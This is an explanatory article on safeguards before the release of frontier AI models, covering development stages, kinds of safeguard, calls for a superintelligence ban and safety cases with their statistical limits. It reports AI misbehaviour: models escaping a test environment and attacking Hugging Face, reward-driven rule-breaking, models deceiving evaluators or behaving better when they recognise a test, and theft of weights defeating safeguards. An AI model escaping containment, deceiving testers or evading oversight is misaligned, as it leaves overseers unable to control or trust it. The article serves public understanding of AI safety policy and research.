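# Safeguards before release for advanced AI whose risks are poorly understood

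## How a model reaches release, and what a safeguard is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build such models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, largely decide for themselves when to release them to people outside the company. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have argued that these companies build more capable models faster than anyone learns what the models may do, and that release should wait for better safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, limit or detect harm from a model, whether built into the model or placed around it. Among people who accept most of this criticism, some want development to stop, while others would settle for stronger defences once a model is in use. Understanding how a model is made makes the dispute easier to follow, because a company can hold a model back at several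 points, the last of which is general release.

### From pretraining to release

This section uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented in September 2026, as its main example because public documents cover most stages of the model's path to release. It uses other models as examples for the remaining stages.

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a vast body of text, and in doing so develops general abilities that no one built in individually. Some of those abilities may be dangerous, and according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), they can arise unpredictably and escape notice. Theft also becomes a risk from this stage on, because the company now holds files worth stealing. The company decides when pretraining begins. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that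 pretraining of its next model would move from November to January so that staff could first strengthen security and alignment (the fit between what a model does and what people intend). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model tries tasks, receives a reward for success, and gets better at whatever earns the reward. Breaking a rule sometimes earns it, so a model may learn to get around a safety restriction, as Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* explained in November 2026. That August, OpenAI paused part of Astra's training after other unreleased models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported the pause in *Η OpenAI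 παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026). The company again decides for itself whether to continue a training run, though OpenAI has started to attach conditions to that decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Full safety cases are still an aspiration in that document. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

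Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. The framework defines capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had raised the possibility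 of a Critical classification earlier, but settled on it only two days before publishing Astra's system card, the document that reports a model's test results. Some lag like this seems hard to avoid, since a model can't be tested until it exists.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, usually comes before any outsider sees the model. By November 2026 OpenAI required a safety review before this step and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Staff first test whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch it when it does not. Internal deployment raises the risk because employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, as the Chinese site IT之家 noted in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI reported in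 *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited staff use of another model exposed failures that its tests had missed. The company paused access, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. Using models to help build their own successors raises a further concern. Anthropic said on 30 November that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

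The next stage is limited access, when a small outside group can use the model. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Limited access can also continue alongside general release. InfoCom reported that OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity requests and planned to give selected defenders a less restricted version. The developer chooses who gets access and may choose badly. A small group of professionals may also never use the model in the ways the general public will.

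General release opens the model to anyone who signs up. Misuse becomes possible at scale, and users may find abilities that no tester looked for. The developer can still change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose files it has published or lost control of. The decision on general release goes through the same internal chain as the earlier decisions, and sometimes the developer decides against release. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, Anthropic paused general release of new advanced models.

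### Six kinds of safeguard

Developers sort their safeguards in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates measures inside the model from measures in the system around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists four kinds of safeguard: alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring. For release decisions, it helps to sort safeguards by function and to add restricted access and protection of the weights, which OpenAI's list leaves out. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model operates.

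| What the safeguard does | Everyday example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the model's behaviour | After safety training, a chatbot declines to write a fake message from a bank | A user rewords the request |
| Blocks misuse | A classifier, a separate program that scans requests, stops one for instructions to make a poison | The program misses unfamiliar wording, or stops a chemistry teacher |
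| Contains the model | A coding assistant runs its programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment | A configuration error leaves a way out |
| Monitors the model | Software reads the log of an assistant's actions and alerts a person when it opens files unrelated to its task | The alert comes after the damage |
| Restricts access | Only security professionals whom the company has vetted can use a less restricted version | A vetted user shares the account |
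| Protects the weights | The files sit on machines that few employees can reach | An insider or a hacker copies them |

These measures depend on one another. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals and then run it with no classifier, no monitor and no check on who is using it, so a single theft can defeat five of the six measures. Containment also needs other measures to back it up. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that isolated environments alone could not hold highly capable models, and when a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error on 20 September 2026, monitors caught it. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, EconoTimes reported, and OpenAI does not claim that its sandboxes are impossible to breach. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical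 Report on Mitigations* (2025) called frontier safeguards "nascent" and set out to document their known limitations.

The six also differ in how much they require a developer to know about the model. A locked machine room works even if nobody can explain the model inside it. Training a model to behave well requires more knowledge, because the developer has to tell whether the training worked in situations that nobody tested. This is where the critics' complaint about understanding becomes relevant to release.

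### Two rates, one of them hard to measure

The critics claim only that the capability of frontier models is growing faster than people's understanding of those models, which may well be growing too.

"Understanding" a model covers three things that are easy to confuse. The first is predicting which abilities a model will have before it has them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) observes that unforeseen abilities appear as developers scale up their systems, and that people often discover them only after release. The second is explaining why a model acts as it does. Developers rely for this partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down (Business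 Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). The third is estimating the chance of harm, which depends on what a model can do, who will try to misuse it, how often, and what defences they will meet. The 2024 paper calls rigorous risk assessment for frontier systems an open challenge.

A developer can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, it might forecast a model's score on a hacking test to within a few points but not know whether the model will hack something without being asked.

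Developers now say much of this themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, opened *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Admissions from people who sell the product carry some weight, though both men also lead companies that kept building it.

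AI capabilities are clearly growing, but the measured speed depends a good deal on the test. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. In September, Astra scored 100% on a hacking test on which GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model for such work, had scored 5.5%. On another hacking test, Astra scored 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30%, according to InfoCom. The improvement was therefore about eighteenfold on the first test and 1.4-fold on the second.

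No comparable index exists for understanding, partly because understanding is hard to score. A capability test works because testers know the right answers in advance and can give every model the same tasks. They can't grade an explanation of a model's behaviour this way, because nobody knows the true reason for the behaviour. Estimates of catastrophic harm are even harder to check, because forecasters learn from records of frequent events, and catastrophes of this kind are rare or have never happened. Prediction of abilities is the most promising of the three, because researchers could record forecasts before training and score them afterwards. However, a good record on past models would not guarantee much about a model that works differently.

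Developers cannot directly measure even the narrower question of whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, of 3 December 2026, acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible situation, so the company relies on proxies, each with its own limits. The proxies also become less reliable as new models are developed. A test environment that seemed real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

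So nobody can check the critics' claim that capability is growing faster than understanding. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that capability is rising on most measures while developers still cannot predict, explain or estimate risk as well as they would like. The weaker claim may be enough for a release decision, which depends on whether people understand the model well enough to release it, however fast either is advancing.

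### From the 2023 papers to four positions

The critique took its present form in 2023. In July of that year Anderljung and colleagues called for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed of developers' work, and ways to enforce compliance, possibly including licences. They also wanted developers to assess risks before each release and use the results to decide whether and how to release the model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues went further in a paper that circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. They called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, on regulators to require access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development, and on developers to carry the burden of proof. Until laws were ready, companies were to make if-then commitments, which are promises to have specified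 safeguards in place if a model reaches a given threshold, or else hold it back. Governments have since held summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these measures were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues reviewed them in February 2026. Outside auditors have gained only some of the proposed access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. In November the company admitted staff from four organisations on terms that some safety researchers consider far narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing,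 but rejected a halt to development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

This history has produced four positions on what should come before release. Some people want to stop building more capable models until the risks are understood well enough to control. Advocates of affirmative safety would let development continue but require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, rather than leaving others to show that it is dangerous. Supporters of capability thresholds would test each model for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide how strong its safeguards must be, or whether the developer must withhold it. Opponents of release gates expect little from advance checks and would focus on monitoring how people use a model, fixing what goes wrong and strengthening society's defences.

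## The case for stopping until the risks are understood

The fullest argument for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. For most of its history MIRI studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, work that its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described in his *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum. It now works mainly to persuade governments to stop the field. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect humanity to die out if any company or state builds superintelligence, AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, with "anything remotely like current techniques".

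Some people who want a halt are less sure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, also discusses how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that 10% was roughly the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The group's 2023 survey produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can doubt several steps of the argument for a halt and still support one.

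### The argument

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its output scores well. No engineer writes in a goal, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe models as grown. In their view, many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. They compare this with human appetite. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. They argue that a very capable system with an unintended goal would be dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere.

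Some researchers reject that last step. According to TVW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the bigger danger. Today's models also mostly do what their users ask, which is some evidence that training shapes goals better than Yudkowsky and Soares think.

Developers would normally settle a disagreement like this by testing. Supporters of a halt reply that tests cannot certify a system able to deceive its testers, because a model with hidden goals could recognise a test and behave as well as a model without them. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a model has hidden goals, and its tests never flag a model without them. If the tests catch nine in ten deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch one in five, a pass lowers it only to about 8%. The catch rate should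 fall as models get better at deception, at least for tests of behaviour. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might stay reliable for longer, but they are immature.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, have the same worry about government review. According to Common Dreams, they argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They said companies might then continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

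Most engineering can tolerate imperfect tests because people learn from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the next aircraft is safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process stops working once an AI system becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. Until then, developers can learn only from systems too weak to resist correction. The first system strong enough to resist is also the first real test of their methods, and if those methods fail, nobody may be able to repair the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no safeguard applied at release is enough, because such a system could do irreversible harm while still in the laboratory, and that the only safe course is not to build it.

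Irreversibility is the most important part of the case for stopping. Drug companies sell some medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, after trials that can miss rare side effects. Few people want to ban drug development, partly because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug. Without irreversibility, the other arguments would support cautious release and quick repair rather than stopping.

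It is also the premise with the least direct evidence, because no system of this kind exists. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company contained them and then strengthened its controls. An optimist could see this as a recoverable failure that gave a useful warning. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that it was recoverable because the agents were still weaker than the people who stopped them. But their premise assumes that AI will overtake its overseers in most abilities at roughly the same time. AI abilities are uneven, and a model might surpass its overseers at hacking well before it could outmanoeuvre them in general, which would give people some time to react.

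### What the proposals would ban

The call for a ban has spread well beyond MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a prohibition. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* listed five Nobel laureates and the former national security official Susan Rice among the signatories. The Statement's brevity probably helped to attract such different people, because they did not have to agree on who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or on how to measure public support.

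Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more detailed proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, they acted partly because AI companies had said they would pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards but, in the view of Sanders's office, had taken no meaningful steps to do so. Anthropic has since delayed work on its next model, but no major developer has stopped. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, which have different triggers.

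| Proposal | What it would stop | Where the line falls | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | AI far better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | "Broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" |
| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | Development of superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | Limits on the computation used in training | Adequate safety measures, possibly decades away |
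| Sanders-Casar bill, permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Nothing |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Development of advanced AI | Training that takes 10²⁵ or more operations | A fully staffed Department of Artificial Intelligence with clear rules in place |

Sanders and Casar appear to have narrowed the permanent ban before they introduced it. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release of 23 September, which appeared in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A system that only matched it would seem to fall outside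 this part of the definition. Neither description explains how to measure the difference.

The pause has a clearer trigger of 10²⁵ operations, a figure that Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, took from the bill's official summary. The threshold measures computation, which tracks ability only loosely. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023, so the pause would probably apply to the successors of all the leading models. As training methods improve, however, developers could reach the same abilities with less computation and stay below the threshold.

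Another clause, on what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics", may close some of that gap. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a ban on systems that can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. It may be the bill's widest provision. TVW mentions reports of existing models trying to deceive evaluators in controlled simulations, so a strict reading could cover products already on sale. But Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concluded that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Stan presents self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which suggests a milder rule. What the clause covers in practice would depend heavily on how the new department applied it.

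The bill would only briefly pause development of AI short of superintelligence. The pause would last until the government is ready, so it could end without anyone understanding the models better. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, according to Tom's Guide. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It could also revoke a company's authorisation, and the government could seize related assets and intellectual property. The sponsors' "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, according to MeriTalk.

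None of this is close to becoming law. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Tom's Guide later reported that it was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A British counterpart, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI and introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted.

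### Objections and replies

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that he rejected a halt because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He therefore disagrees with MIRI partly about whether the risk can be controlled, and evidence could in principle change his mind.

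Supporters of a halt argue that it is feasible because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and verify how their owners use them. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the bill's threshold, would occupy roughly 3,000 H100s for a hundred days. Inspectors could plausibly track purchases on that scale. But 3,000 chips need only about four megawatts of power, so an ordinary industrial building could hold them, and satellite pictures alone would not reveal a violation. Inspectors would need sales records and access to sites.

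Verification also gets harder as more chips go into circulation and training becomes more efficient, so any action is better taken early. Restrictions on research are even harder to enforce, because much of the work leaves little physical trace. The technical plan is plausible for the largest projects but weaker for small, secret ones. Politics is a more immediate obstacle. According to the draft treaty itself, governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

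Trump also describes AI as a race with China, and the fear that a less careful state would build advanced AI first is a serious objection to a halt in one country. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would start the pause without one, but would also direct the government to seek agreements abroad and use export controls. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* likewise treats a domestic ban as a first step towards a treaty. A national law would at least bind all of a country's companies at once, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it.

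Yudkowsky and Soares's more basic reply is that a superintelligence nobody can control would not benefit the country that builds it. If they are right about control, this answers the objection for superintelligence. But the pause would also stop much weaker systems that an army or intelligence service could control and use, and a rival that kept building those would gain an advantage. The American pause is therefore more vulnerable to this objection than the treaty, which would bind the main rivals. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse their ban. He had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

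ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, quickly objected to the bill after its announcement, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Existing tools could do a lot of good during a pause, but ITIF's point is about more capable systems. Any treatment that only those systems could find would come later or not at all. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much risk the delay would remove.

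The hardest objection for supporters of a halt to answer is that safety research needs capable models to study. Some problems, such as a model recognising that it is being tested, may show up clearly only in advanced systems, and decades of theory did not produce a method for controlling superintelligence. Supporters can reasonably reply that researchers still understand existing models poorly and could spend years studying them during a freeze. But supporters also argue that lessons from weak systems cannot be trusted to carry over to systems smarter than their overseers. If that is right, studying today's models may never produce the scientific consensus that the Statement requires. The ban could then last indefinitely unless researchers developed a theory they could trust before fully testing it. Yudkowsky has suggested using the time to raise human intelligence, so that more capable researchers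 can attempt such a theory.

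## The case for proof of safety before release

Affirmative safety is less drastic than a halt. A developer could keep building models, but before releasing one it would need to make what *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) calls "a proactive case" that its activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. Regulators would decide which risks count and how much of each is acceptable. A developer that could not make the case could not release the model, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

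### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers spend a month trying to get a new model to help with a cyberattack, and fail. The model may be unable to help, or a more patient attacker might have succeeded in the second month. If critics have to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, the failed attempts are not enough on their own, and the developer must also explain why those testers would have found the ability if the model had it. Bengio and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of proof partly because current tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out.

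Wasil and colleagues illustrate the point with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss, argued that those flights did not guarantee the next launch would be safe, because the seals were not behaving as their designers expected and nobody fully understood why.

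Advocates borrow the principle from older industries. According to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, regulators came to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question. In nuclear power, a regulator may have to approve a safety case before anyone builds or operates a plant. Aviation has numerical targets, which *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives as one failure in 10 million flight hours for an aircraft and one in a billion for each key component. All three industries have an advantage over developers of frontier AI models because their products have fairly narrow uses, such as a drug that treats a particular disease at a particular dose.

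Proponents differ over when developers should have to prove safety and who should judge the proof. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a certain level of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety, so developers would need that evidence before training. Bengio and colleagues would have governments set the limits and hold developers liable if their safety claims turn out to be false. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a hypothetical single project to build artificial general intelligence, and would require its technical teams to convince the project's board at each of a series of preset thresholds. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues would have companies start writing safety cases now for their own decisions, but warn regulators not to rely on them until the methods improve.

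### Building a safety case

A safety case begins with a claim about outcomes. Buhl and colleagues give the example that a system has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A statement such as "We ran the best available tests" doesn't qualify because it describes a process.

The developer then states the scope, the conditions under which the claim holds, including who can use the model, which tools it has, which safeguards are running and how long the case is valid. A case for a model on the developer's own servers does not cover the same model once its weights are public. Buhl and colleagues give an example that allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must write a new case.

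Nobody can directly test whether a model "cannot help attackers", so the developer uses sub-arguments to break that claim into smaller ones until it reaches something testable, such as whether the model scores below a cybersecurity apprentice on a given set of tasks. Each step adds an assumption, such as that the list of smaller claims is complete or that the test resembles a real attack. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, ask developers to write these assumptions into the safety case, along with "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

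The evidence can be test scores, trials with human volunteers, expert judgement or records of how the developer trained the model. Someone who didn't write the case then reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each smaller claim and whether those claims add up to the large one, and may rerun some tests. Until the case convinces the reviewer, the system is presumed unsafe.

Reviewers can still miss what a safety case leaves out. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, therefore want independent experts to write a "risk case" against each release. They took the term from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from the field of safety engineering in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were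 meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history doesn't show that adding a risk case would do harm here. A developer usually gains from a release, so paying someone to argue against it seems useful.

Feakins and colleagues make a more damaging criticism. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because the test planes didn't crash. Most work on AI safety cases starts with a finished model and looks for reasons to release it. They warn that this can produce "paper safety", where the document only justifies a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similar doubts and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Starting the case before training would answer some of this criticism, because the case could still change what the developer builds.

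### Unable, prevented or trustworthy

Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument for a model's safety by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant who can't walk, he might be in jail, or he might be someone who doesn't steal. The corresponding arguments about a model are that it lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards prevent the harm, and that it would behave well even with the ability and the opportunity.

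The easiest safety argument to make is that a model is unable to cause a particular harm. Experts list the ways a model could cause the harm and design safe tasks that require the same skills. The developer trains the model to do those tasks, in case it has hidden abilities, and shows that it still fails. If it also fails much easier versions, there is a margin of safety.

The argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm weakens as models improve, even before they become dangerous. A prompt or tool that testers overlook hardly matters while a model is far short of a dangerous ability, but it might be enough to close a narrow gap. A more capable model may also be better at concealing what it can do. Eventually the claim of inability becomes false. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would have some of the dangerous abilities on their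 list. This has already happened in cybersecurity. Goemans and colleagues built their template around inability in November 2024 because it was the simplest and best understood argument. By September 2026, nobody could honestly have used that argument for Astra, given the model's Critical rating.

The developer must then show that its safeguards work, which means measuring how hard they are to evade. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could be done. A hired team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many hours each success takes. The developer combines the result with an estimate of how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, then compares the expected harm with and without the model. Testing continues after release, and the developer has to strengthen the safeguards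 or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. This method lets others check a developer's claim that its safeguards are strong. However, it covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so the safety case needs a separate argument that the model adds no comparable risk in the hands of experts or governments.

Trustworthiness is the hardest to establish, since tests cannot cover every situation. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking inside the model, and propose a test of the tools for doing so. A developer would receive 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, and would try to identify the ones that have learned to disobey when they infer that nobody is watching. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internal workings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth possibility, relying on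 the judgement of credible AI advisers, but somebody must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

### A small case for a model with cyber skills

A hypothetical coding model finds security flaws about as well as a trained beginner but seldom turns one into a working attack. A short case for releasing it, loosely adapted from the template by Goemans and colleagues, might look like this.

| Part of the case | What the developer writes | What could defeat it |
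|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not enable a technical non-expert to attack a power or water company as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could | The main danger comes from experts, who work faster with the model |
| Scope | Access through the developer's servers for six months, with a fixed set of tools | Someone steals the weights |
| Inability | Even after extra training, the model fails tasks that involve turning a flaw into an attack | The tasks are unlike real systems |
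| Safeguards | A classifier blocks requests to look for flaws in infrastructure software | A user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces |
| Evidence | Task scores, a trial of novices with and without the model, and records of attempts to evade the classifier | The volunteers were less persistent than real attackers |
| Review | Outside experts repeat some of the tests and look for missing routes to harm | The experts see only what the developer shows them |

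The case combines two kinds of argument because the model is weak at one half of the job and fairly good at the other. If novices in the trial did as well as apprentices, the claim would fail. The developer could then limit access to security professionals and write a different case for release to that group.

One gap would remain, because nobody can design a test for a kind of attack nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release to catch new kinds. Feakins and colleagues object that the template presents this monitoring as evidence that there is no risk of novel attacks, without an argument to connect the two. They are right, because monitoring might limit the damage from a new attack but cannot show in advance that there won't be one. On this point, the developer is promising only to respond effectively once the system is released, which is less than affirmative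 safety requires.

### How safe is safe enough

A quantitative risk threshold is the probability of a given harm above which the developer has to hold the model back. Ideally it also specifies a period, since one chance in 1,000 per year is a much higher risk than one in 1,000 per century. Advocates' illustrative figures vary widely. Clymer and colleagues mention one in 1,000 for a catastrophe during the period of use, Wasil and colleagues suggest one in 100,000 for loss of control, and Buhl and colleagues give an example of one in 10 million a year. These figures cover different harms and periods, but they show little agreement on what is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues declined to give a number because they thought nobody could reliably check one.

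Simple statistics show how hard the checking is. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

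To get the upper bound on a model's failure rate down to one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If the public uses the model 1.2 billion times a week, a rate of one in a million would mean 1,200 failures a week. The true number might be far lower, even zero, but the developer could not tell from the tests. Bringing the bound down to one failure a week would take 3.6 billion trials without a failure, equal to three weeks of public use. A rate of 1,200 failures a week is tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are usable help with a weapon.

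Testing works much better for common harms than for rare ones. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to check for a harm that occurs 1% of the time, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. For rare catastrophic harms, Kaur finds that existing test sets are too small by several orders of magnitude.

Even 3 million trials may be much weaker evidence than they appear, because trials of a model are rarely independent. Testers often write a limited number of prompts and generate variations on them. If 3 million prompts come from 1,000 basic ones, and the model treats all the variations of each alike, there are effectively only 1,000 trials and the bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. The problem would be worse if the model detected that it was being tested and behaved well as a result, since all the trials might then share a single cause.

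Test conditions are rarely realistic either. The calculation assumes that the public's requests resemble the testers', but attackers search for whatever makes the model fail, and millions of users can search far harder than any test team. Once one of them finds a way, others can copy it, so failures would come in bursts, with perhaps none for months and then thousands in a day.

Better tests can reduce the number of trials needed. In Kaur's example, a skilled attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. One failure of this attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean results from an ordinary set of prompts for a one-in-1,000 harm. These rates are invented, though, and a developer would need some way to learn the real ones.

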